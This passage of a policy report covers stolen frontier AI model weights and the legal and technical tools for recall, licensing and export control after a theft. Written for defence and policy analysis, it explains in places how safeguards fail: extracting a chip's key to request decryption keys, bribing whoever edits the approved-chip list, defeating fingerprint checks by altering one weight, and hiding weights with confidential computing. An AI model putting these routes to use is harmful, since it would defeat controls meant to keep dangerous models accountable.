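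Someone with a stolen model has no such reason to give it up, because its danger to other people may be what makes it useful. Deleting one copy also doesn't reduce the number in use if the holder has another on a drive. The three theft situations differ in how much of the recall process still works.

| Condition for a recall | Secret state copy | Criminal copies | Public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority can find the holder | No, because it doesn't know the copy exists | Seldom, and usually only after an attack | Yes for large hosts, mostly no for private users |
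| The holder wants to cooperate | No, and foreign courts cannot compel a government | No | Many businesses do, others don't |
| The authority can count the copies | No | No | No, once people have downloaded the file |

Only a public leak leaves much for a recall to work on, and then mainly among large companies.

### Hosts, cloud providers and police

A regulator that wants to stop copies the developer does not hold can start with the websites that distribute them. In 2023 Meta had to rely on copyright notices of doubtful validity to get LLaMA files removed. A statute could let a regulator order the removal of stolen weights without a copyright claim, which would make takedowns quicker and harder to contest. These orders would still not reach copies shared by torrent or kept on private drives.

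An order to a cloud company could do more than make the file harder to find, because it would stop a model from running. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". They would also have had to record a customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, and keep those records for seven years. Investigators could have used the records to trace an attack to whoever rented the machines.

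However, because of the bill's thresholds, these duties would not have reached most holders of stolen models. They would have applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, and only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. If one accelerator performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second, a cluster needs 50,000 of them to qualify. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would together perform about 1.3 × 10^17. A thief who rented that many to run a stolen frontier model would need almost 25 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for training a covered model.

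Lower thresholds would bring in many ordinary customers, and the cloud company would still have to work out which of them was running the stolen model. Comparing the files' digital fingerprints is easy to defeat, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. More robust comparisons are possible, but they would require the company to inspect what customers keep in memory. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is using it, is meant to prevent such inspection, and a thief can use it to hide stolen weights from the cloud company just as a developer can use it to hide its own. An order is therefore most useful when investigators already have a name or an address, for instance from the traffic in an attack.

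Police can also seize the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists the seizure of illicit chips among the ways to enforce a worldwide pause on large training runs. Training a frontier model takes a data centre, which is hard to hide, but sixty-four accelerators fit into eight servers in a rented room. Losing them would hurt a criminal group that had bought them, but the group could start again with a backup of the weights and rented chips. A group that rents from the start has no hardware to lose. Police also need the cooperation of the government wherever the machines are, and no police force will raid another country's intelligence agency.

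### Weights that run only on approved chips

The developer can also try to make the stolen file useless in advance. It encrypts the weights and arranges for the decryption key to reach only chips it has approved:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it measures the software it has loaded and signs a report of the result with its secret key.
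3. The developer's key server checks the certificate, the report and a list of approved chips.
4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only that chip can read it.
5. The chip decrypts the weights internally and never passes them on in readable form.

Someone who copies the encrypted file gets meaningless data. Encryption also makes an orderly recall easier, because if the keys expire every few days, the developer can stop a model at every approved site by not renewing them, even where another company owns the machines.

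Commercial chips already do part of this, but not yet well enough to stop an attacker who can get at the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the field's most important work. It places confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth, and lists both as work still to do. Several contributors work for companies that could profit from the agenda, which is a reason for caution about the ranking but gives little reason to doubt that the work is unfinished.

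A break in the scheme can be permanent. If the key to the weights leaks, anyone who saved the encrypted file can read it, and re-encrypting the developer's copy does not help. Someone who extracts the secret key from one approved chip can imitate that chip and request the key to the weights from the server. The developer can remove the chip from its list afterwards, but the weights have already leaked. Theft of a manufacturer's signing key would be worse, because the thief could create certificates for chips that do not exist. The list of approved chips would then be the main defence, and bribing an employee who can edit it may be easier than opening a chip.

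The risk grows with the number of approved chips. If each chip independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking its secret key, the chance that at least one key leaks in a year is about 0.1% with 1,000 chips and about 9.5% with 100,000. A model that serves the public needs far more chips than one for a few vetted customers, so the models with the most users would be the hardest to protect this way.

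Encryption also does not protect weights stolen in readable form, for example during training on machines without this protection. Stopping those copies from running would require restrictions in the thief's own chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it receives a fresh permit, and "model locking", which would restrict the models that a chip can run. They concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Accelerators already in use lack these features, and a thief needs only a few dozen. They could run stolen models for as long as they lasted, even if every new chip had the features from next year.

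### Whether a partial shutdown is worth having

Defenders of shutdown powers can reply that an authority does not have to reach every copy. Nearly everyone who uses a frontier model does so through the developer or its hosts, so switching off the official service stops most of the use. This argument is strong if the danger is a fault in the model, because a model that deletes its users' files or attacks other systems unprompted does damage roughly in proportion to how much people use it.

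The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. Suppose stolen copies account for 2% of a model's use but 60% of the serious attacks involving it, because criminals prefer a copy without filters. Shutting down the official service would then prevent about 98% of accidents but at most 40% of attacks, and fewer if some attackers could buy access to a stolen copy. It would also take the model away from almost everyone using it for defence, so the shutdown would mainly affect people who obey it, as in the inversion argument against staged release. The shutdown would be more useful if a single government had the only stolen copy, because criminals would then lose access to the model.

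Authorities that can only order a full shutdown or do nothing will often choose badly after a theft. Article 93 allows a restriction short of recall, and the Kill Switch Act would let officials limit access to a model or reduce its capabilities before stopping it. Officials could then keep the model running for vetted defenders, as the Commerce Department eventually did with Mythos 5. To decide this on the first day, they would need evidence of who else had the weights. A reporting rule like SB 1047's 72-hour requirement could provide that evidence if the developer had noticed the theft.

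## The US pre-release review of 2026: licensing and the holder of stolen weights

Licensing starts earlier than shutdown and recall, which deal with a model that is already running. A company needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model, and the government can attach conditions and withdraw permission if the company breaks them.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, was an early statement of the idea for frontier models. It proposed safety standards (including risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outsiders), a duty to register and report, and enforcement powers that could include licences. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body with the power to audit them.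 Developers would also have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. None of these conditions is specifically about guarding weights, which is odd because the senators had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak in June.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call such a system "approval regulation" and consider requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights or opening an API. They draw on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. A nuclear operator needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and the plant must include features that prevent accidents. For a frontier model, Mark and Scher say the equivalent features include air-gapped networks and measures against copying the weights. Regulators can therefore make weight security a condition of a licence instead of assuming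 it.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The US government has a voluntary review of AI models but no licensing law for them. President Trump set up the review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had cancelled an earlier signing in May because he disliked the text. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that officials cut the government's planned time with each model from 90 days to 30 to satisfy the industry.

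The review has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattacks, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not allow these steps to be read as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the order could hardly have provided that authority, since it invokes no statute that would support a licence. But the order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model, so a model might never reach the public.

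Officials completed the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who uses them. In November the administration withheld key documents from the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

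### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI went through an early version of this review before the framework existed. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). About 20 companies got access to the model on 26 June. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

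OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including defenders.

Analysts on both the left and the right call the result licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused when its own request came two weeks later. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

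The administration describes its policy differently. According to the order, the government works with industry and refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. PBS reported that Trump told reporters in May that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The White House offices asked for the GPT-5.6 limits while still building the framework, so officials can also present the episode as a stopgap that lasted under two weeks.

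The analysts are right about the pressure on a large American developer. After June, it would be reckless to refuse a request. In one respect, the review gives a company less than a licence would, because a licence normally has published conditions, and an applicant who meets them can expect to get it and can usually appeal if refused. Under the review, a developer has to guess the conditions. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this discretion to favour political allies or companies in which the president's family has invested. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with disclosure and court review.

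### What a theft would do to the review

The framework covers only closed models, so its definition depends on the weights being secret. According to Axios, nothing in the text restricts open models after their release. If someone posted a covered model's weights online, a company hosting the copy might argue that the model was now open. The drafters may have addressed this, but nobody outside the process can check.

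Because the review is short, the scheme is fairly robust against theft during the review itself. Under the formula used for Project Glasswing, a one-month stage would on average be free of stolen copies for about 79% of its length, even at the high theft rate of 0.5 per month. Theft before the review starts is the greater danger. A developer's staff may use a model for months before release, and officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. If a developer holds a model for two months before the review, the chance that someone has already stolen a copy is about 63% at the same rate, and about 4% at a rate of 0.02 per month.

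A thief who did this would have the model while government testers were only starting and every other defender was still waiting for it. A state could use its secret copy to search American systems for flaws during the same weeks that officials were using their copy to do so.

The review could also create a new target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat information in federal systems may attract attackers. It is unclear whether the government would receive the weights themselves. If testers only send requests to the developer's servers, the only added risk is a breach of that access. If the weights are also copied to federal machines, attackers could steal them from there as well as from the developer. The order calls for protections against outside attackers and insiders when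 the government has access, and the storage rules and logs are consistent with that.

In one respect, the order provides for theft better than the companies' own safety frameworks do. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing mostly left these defenders out. The order gave the department 30 days to issue directives and guidance, but no obvious new money. If criminals later obtained a copy of a model, officials would already have instructions to widen these defenders' access to it.

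### Amodei's plan and a wait that a rival can skip

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace such arrangements with a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for it. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators to their laboratories. They would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed some of its own training.

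Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had defended the June order against the company, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related worry about Amodei's first essay in September, asking why the company winning the race should set its pace.

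The charge is somewhat convincing about the tests and resident evaluators, since a company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for them more easily than a start-up can. It is less convincing about the wait, which would most hold back the company with the strongest model, and would slow Anthropic first if it is in the lead.

Waiting creates a different problem if a rival has copied the new model, because the rival can use it for research immediately while the developer still uses its old one. The size of the problem depends largely on how many chips the rival has. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, and the rival has a fraction *c* of the developer's chips. For each month of progress the developer makes, the rival makes *s* × *c* months. The rival progresses faster than the developer only if *s* × *c* is more than 1.

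If the new model doubles the speed of research, and the developer and the rival holding the stolen weights have the same number of chips, the rival does six months' work during a 90-day wait while the developer does three. The developer loses three months of its lead, which is serious when the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only four to seven months. If the rival has a quarter of the chips, it does only a month and a half of work, and the developer's lead grows even during the wait. Research does not scale exactly with the number of chips, but a rival with fewer chips would probably still gain less. A rival with 64 accelerators could run a stolen model but would have far too few to build its successor.

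Only one of the three kinds of holder, a state or a large company with state backing, could therefore gain much from the wait. A criminal group wants the model for attacks and does not plan to train another. After a public leak, American competitors would also have the file, but the law could make them wait too, while foreign laboratories would be free to start.

The wait would still do some good after a theft. Most obviously, it gives testers time to find faults in a model before those faults affect the next one, so the developer's own next model would be safer whatever a rival did. But a developer would have an incentive to suspect a theft, since that would help it argue for an exemption, so here too an independent body should judge the evidence.

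### Reaching a holder who never applied

A regulator can punish a licensed company by revoking its licence. This is a severe penalty for a business that depends on selling access to its models, but it has no effect on a holder of stolen weights who never applied for a licence and has no customers to lose. Any effective measure against such a holder has to target the person, their machines or their money.

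US law already has something close to an offence of possessing stolen weights. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who possesses a trade secret knowing it was stolen can go to prison for up to ten years, or fifteen if they meant to benefit a foreign government. For the ten-year offence, prosecutors must also show that the person meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. A hobbyist who only wants to try a leaked model may not meet that test. Information also counts as a trade secret only while it is not generally known, so the offence depends on the weights staying secret. After a public leak, a defendant could argue that the weights were no longer a trade secret.

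Congress could write a new offence without these limits, but it might face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code as speech because people read it, but an appeals court distinguished object code, which instructs a machine. That case is not binding, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear enough that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.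 A ban limited to weights that the holder knows to be stolen would probably be easier to defend than a ban on possessing any powerful model, because it would not cover weights that a developer chose to publish.

**Customer checks by cloud providers.** A law could require companies that rent out accelerators to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. The Commerce Department proposed this for foreign customers in January 2024, and also proposed that providers report those who train large models. The reporting rule, like SB 1047's rules for computing clusters, would miss someone who only runs a stolen model.

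A provider could look for suspicious patterns, but it would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose 10,000 customers each rent at least 64 accelerators, and ten of them are running a stolen model. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 208 customers, about 200 of them innocent. That may be tolerable if the provider phones the customers it flags, but cutting off their service first would be hard to justify.

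The Treasury can impose sanctions that freeze a named person's or company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open-weight models, and that there has also been talk of making companies liable for hosting those models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others warned against broad restrictions. Their objection would be weaker for stolen weights, because a host that refuses those gives up no lawful product. Sanctions or liability could deter large hosts from offering a leaked model, as long as officials could show where it came from.

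**Prosecution for attacks.** The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes it lists cover identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. These crimes are the same whether the attacker used a licensed model, an open one or a stolen copy, so this part of the order does not depend on the weights being secret. But it can be used only after an attack, and only if the police find the attacker.

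| Tool | State with a secret copy | Criminal group | Anonymous downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession offence | Almost no effect, since its officials are at home and protected | Adds a charge and a reason to seize machines once police have a suspect | Deters businesses and cautious hobbyists |
| Customer checks | No effect if the state has its own chips, little if it uses front companies | Raises costs, but stolen identities and foreign hosts offer ways round | Probably the most useful tool, since few people own enough chips |
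| Sanctions | Possible only after someone discovers the copy | Make it harder for a named group to collect payments | Reach a named host, not an unknown user |
| Prosecution for attacks | Seldom leads to an arrest | Works where local police cooperate | Reaches only those who go on to attack someone |

None of the four tools does much against a state that holds stolen weights. A government that learned another state had stolen weights would probably respond through diplomacy or its own intelligence services. Against criminal groups, the tools work best together. Investigators can identify a suspect from a customer record, carry out a search, and hold the suspect on a possession charge while they look into the attacks. People who download the weights are the easiest to discourage and usually the least dangerous.

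### Five licensed firms and the weakest of them

The overall risk of theft can be high even if a licensing authority is satisfied that each company is fairly secure. Suppose each of five licensed firms has an independent 10% chance of having a model's weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and over three years it is 79%. To bring the yearly figure down to 10%, each firm would have to reduce its own risk to about 2.1%.

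Firms are unlikely to face equal risks of theft, and one careless firm can account for most of the total. If four firms each have a 2% risk and the fifth has 30%, the chance of at least one theft is about 35%. Eliminating the risk at the four safer firms would lower that only to 30%, while reducing the fifth firm's risk to 2% would lower it to just under 10%. If the five models are about equally capable, an authority should therefore spend most of its effort on the worst firm, though that firm may be the least willing to admit inspectors.

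The assumption of independence is doubtful. Frontier developers buy chips from the same few manufacturers, rent servers from the same cloud companies and run much of the same software, so one undiscovered flaw could expose several of them. They may also use the same contractors, and the same foreign agency may be trying to break into all of them. One theft can make others easier, because the thief can use the stolen model to attack other firms.

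Shared weaknesses make thefts more likely to happen together, which a single percentage doesn't show. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a common flaw exposes all five firms at once, and the rest of each firm's 10% risk is independent. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 41% to about 28%, but the chance of losing all five models rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 20. An authority that had planned for one loss, perhaps by asking the other developers to help defenders, would be unprepared for the loss of all five.

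One theft can also make others less likely, because a thief who has one firm's model may not bother with four similar ones, and a known theft puts every other firm on guard. These effects are probably weaker than the effect of the shared flaws, because a state that stole a model would keep quiet and would have reasons to study more than one company's work.

### Licensing as a way to enforce security

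Licensing may look like the remedy for the theft of model weights. Companies say that strict security at one firm achieves little while others lag behind, and they mostly judge their own compliance. A licensing agency could set one minimum standard for every company and send inspectors to check it. It could also offer companies help with security in return. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, also described by the Congressional Research Service, directs the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure its data centres and AI technology, which could mean shared intelligence and joint testing. The licensing agency could make such help routine and require companies to act on it.

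This is a good case for licensing, and the arithmetic supports it, since improving the worst firm brings the greatest gain. But it favours licensing the training of a model over licensing its release. By the time a developer seeks permission to release a model, the weights have existed for some time, and refusing permission leaves a file that is still worth stealing. A training licence would apply before there was anything to steal, and a company would have to show that its enclaves, staff checks and limits on outgoing data were ready before it started a large run. The June review is a release check, and nothing known about it requires a developer to secure its own copy of the weights. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to create a different system, but only a weak argument for the current review.

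A training licence would need an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher think the bigger practical obstacle is that rule-making may be too slow for AI. A detailed list of security measures could be out of date before it took effect. An agency could instead specify the class of attacker that a firm must withstand, as RAND's levels do, and let inspectors update the tests.

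Strict security standards would also keep some companies out of the market, because a start-up cannot easily build a facility that withstands a foreign intelligence service. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would then be stronger than it is against Amodei's wait. The standards would be easier to defend if they applied only to models well ahead of any open model, a limit similar to the EU Code's, because they would then not affect most small developers.

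Revocation would also have to change. A company that lost its licence for poor security would normally have to stop training and selling, but its weights would still be on the same poorly secured machines, and it would have less revenue to pay for security. A revocation order should require the company to move the weights offline or destroy them, with inspectors watching.

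## The US export rule on model weights of January 2025

An export licence governs where a company may send finished model weights, while a developer licence governs what it may train or release. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule for model weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply.

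The Commerce Control List describes items ranging from machine tools to software and gives each entry a number. An exporter looks up the item to see whether it needs a licence for a given country, customer and use. BIS, the bureau that runs the system, reviews some applications with a presumption of approval and others with a presumption of denial. Sending a file over the internet counts as an export, as does shipping a crate. A company can face civil penalties for an honest mistake, and a person who breaks the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. The system works on exporters who know what they are sending and would be deterred by these penalties.

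### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls this the first export control on model weights. BIS chose a high threshold because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world, so controlling those would have achieved nothing.

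BIS used a simple network to explain how to count training operations. For each piece of training data, the network performs two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out the corrections, so training N weights on D pieces of data takes 6 × N × D operations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at any one step, so a model of that design would need about 160 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of open models have reported using tens of trillions. A closed model as capable as Kimi K3 might have stayed below the threshold, unless its later training added many more operations. BIS treated the count as a stand-in for capability and was willing to consider better measures.

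The entry did not cover published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. Companies could also fine-tune an open model and export the result, within generous limits on the extra training. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too, because nobody would have a reason to divert them. As open models improved, this exemption would have extended to more capable closed models.

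BIS would normally have refused a licence for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 close allies. Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel were outside that group. Companies headquartered within it could have stored weights without a licence at sites that met certain security conditions, almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The rule also applied to foreign developers who trained their models on chips subject to US export law.

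The rule put no new limits on API access. BIS wanted the weights to stay in a few secure places while people elsewhere used the models over the internet. In June 2026, Commerce went further and issued an "is informed" letter that restricted access to the models themselves.

### Security conditions for copies abroad

A foreign site would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and pass a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor. Its server rooms could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock or respond to an intrusion alarm within 15 minutes. Anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country needed an escort to enter. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used.

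The strongest condition limited outgoing data. For every interface to the weights, the operator had to work out the data rate that the interface's proper purpose required and cap outgoing data at that rate. If someone could extract the weights at that rate within six months, the interface could offer access only through a narrow API that the operator had checked for ways to extract the model.

Sending a 1-terabyte file over six months requires about half a megabit a second, and sending Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes requires about 1.4 megabits a second. A stolen copy stays ahead of open models for roughly six months, so a thief who copied the weights more slowly would end up with little of value. A busy public service has to send data much faster than this, so its protection would have depended on how well the operator had checked the API.

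These conditions applied only to exports. A developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no licence, so the rule set no minimum security standard for those copies, which thieves would most want.

### The rescission and what is in force now

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

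That did not formally repeal the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* says BIS had only started the repeal. BIS planned to publish a formal notice and, later, a replacement, but gave no dates. A month later, Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, found no replacement by August 2026, and none appears to have come out since.

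In December 2026, therefore, BIS does not seem to enforce any general licence requirement for closed weights. If it never published the notice, entry 4E091 may still be in the regulations, unused. The Export Control Reform Act, which was the legal basis for the June 2026 letter, remains in force. The older controls on chips and the bans on dealing with embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and certain military users also remain. Under export law, an American developer could probably send its best model's weights to a data centre in most countries without a licence and without meeting any of the 2025 security conditions.

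### Why the rule could not stop a thief

The Bureau of Industry and Security stated its premise openly, assessing that the most advanced closed models were "closely held by their developers". It said that few people could use such a model, and it included those who had stolen the weights among them. It also warned that thieves could copy weights and send them anywhere in an instant, and gave this as a reason for strict rules on lawful exports.

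Limiting exports of model weights reduces the risk of theft, because each copy abroad is another place to steal them from. But a licence requirement does not stop anyone from stealing the copies held in the United States. Refusing a licence to an honest company in Warsaw, for example, does not make a data centre in California more secure.

Some parts of the rule would still have been useful after a theft. The conditions on foreign sites would have protected the next model, and a data centre that broke them could have lost its special permission to receive American chips. A cloud company might have been guilty of aiding a violation if it had helped to train a controlled model for a customer with headquarters outside the 18 allies and the customer had then sent the weights home without a licence. A developer in the United States whose carelessness allowed a theft would probably have escaped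 liability, because having weights stolen is not the same as exporting them.

The rule would also have let prosecutors charge a thief who sent controlled weights to China with exporting them without a licence. That offence carries a longer maximum sentence than possessing a stolen trade secret, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that the thief meant to give anyone an economic benefit.

General Prohibition 10, an older provision of the export regulations, might have reached further. It forbids people to buy, store, use, finance or service an item when they know that somebody exported it illegally. Alongside the rescission, BIS issued guidance on applying it to advanced Chinese chips (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). BIS could have applied it to stolen weights too, which would have put hosting companies and their customers at legal risk as well as the thief. BIS could also have put a foreign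 company that used the weights on its Entity List, a blacklist that cuts companies off from American chips and software.

Without an enforced entry for weights, these tools are much weaker. A theft breaks export law only if the destination or the recipient would have required a licence anyway, so prosecutors must rely mainly on laws against hacking and trade secret theft.

Even the full rule would have had no effect on a government with a secret copy until somebody discovered the copy. It would have been more useful against criminals who needed a legitimate company to host or pay for the model. After a public leak, the rule could have undermined itself in the same way as the EU Code. If leaked weights counted as "published", the entry would no longer have covered the leaked model or any weaker closed model. The conditions for data centres referred to "intentional publication", but the entry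 itself did not. Any future version should exempt only weights that the developer chose to publish.

### Chip controls as a second barrier

Someone who steals the weights also needs chips to run them, and chips cannot be copied like files. BIS has required licences to export advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it extended the requirement to more countries a year later. These controls do not depend on the weights being secret, so they still apply after a theft.

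However, they mainly target much larger amounts of hardware than one stolen model needs. BIS rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. A group of 64 H100s, enough to serve Kimi K3 to many users, scores about 1 million. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer in most countries receive chips with a combined score of 26.9 million a year without a licence, enough for 26 such groups.

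Smugglers also move far more than 64 chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At an assumed $50,000 each, that is at least 3,200 chips, or 50 groups of 64.

Renting chips abroad is easier, because the thief doesn't have to import anything. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which offered accelerators. Morrison Foerster reports that, for BIS, access to computing power can now be a warning sign or require a licence. But the BIS policy statement of May 2025 concerns chips used to train AI models, and a thief only has to run the stolen model. The Diffusion Rule expressly allowed approved data centres to rent out chips for running models.

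BIS cannot take back chips that other countries already hold. In 2025 China had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and the United States had roughly three-quarters. China's share is more than enough to run a stolen model, but it limits what China could build with one. Under the formula used for Amodei's proposed wait, a rival with a fifth of the developer's chips makes faster progress only if the stolen model speeds up research more than fivefold. National totals are a crude guide to what one laboratory can use, but they suggest that chip controls are much better at stopping a state from exploiting a theft on a large scale than at stopping anyone from running a copy.

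Chip controls may also make theft more tempting. A country that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model can still run one that someone else trained. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to make its developers guard their weights.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had earlier restricted the export of strong encryption software, which it classified as a munition, to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while companies pressed for change. The government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

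The best-known case is PGP, a program for encrypting email that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a working program.

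The controls made honest users less secure. American companies sold weakened versions of their products abroad, and common software kept supporting the weak encryption keys long after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use these keys.

| | Encryption program in the 1990s | Frontier model weights in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a copy out | Minutes, or a printed book | Hours to months, because the file is terabytes in size |
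| Making further copies | Almost free | Almost free |
| Making one from scratch | A good programmer with published mathematics | A training run that few organisations can afford |
| Running it | Any home computer | Dozens of accelerators |
| Useful life | Many years | Months, until open models catch up |

Weights differ from encryption mostly in how hard it is to get the first copy. Any competent programmer abroad could write an encryption program, so export controls on encryption were unlikely to work even if nobody smuggled a program out. Hardly anyone can train a frontier model, so a government that keeps the original safe does deny it to others. Once a copy has leaked, weights are much more like PGP, although most individuals still lack the hardware to run them at home.

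The short useful life of weights also makes the controls more effective. Encryption controls that failed after a year achieved very little, because the program was still as useful as ever. If a model's weights leak after a year, open models may already have caught up with it.

Encryption has remained on the control list, although broad exceptions now cover most of it. According to a note in the regulations, BIS controls encryption software because of what it can do, not because of any information it conveys, and treats it like a physical product. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to model weights, since people can't read them.

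### Whether open models make the control pointless

BIS wanted weights both controlled and secured because a single diversion could be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model, for example, might keep its full abilities for good. BIS also thought that slowing the spread would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. These are good reasons to secure weights at home as much as abroad, but the rule's conditions applied only abroad.

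In a July 2026 test, the best closed models were still much better at cyberattacks than Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Critics who say that controlling closed weights achieves nothing when a nearly equal model is freely available are therefore not yet right about cyberattacks, though their argument is stronger than it was in January 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result was a model running code of its own choosing, which the best closed models achieved for about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 for none. On a simulated company network, the strongest closed models completed the attack six or seven times in ten attempts, and Kimi K3 once. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer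 safeguards, so the comparison is close to what a thief would gain by stealing the weights.

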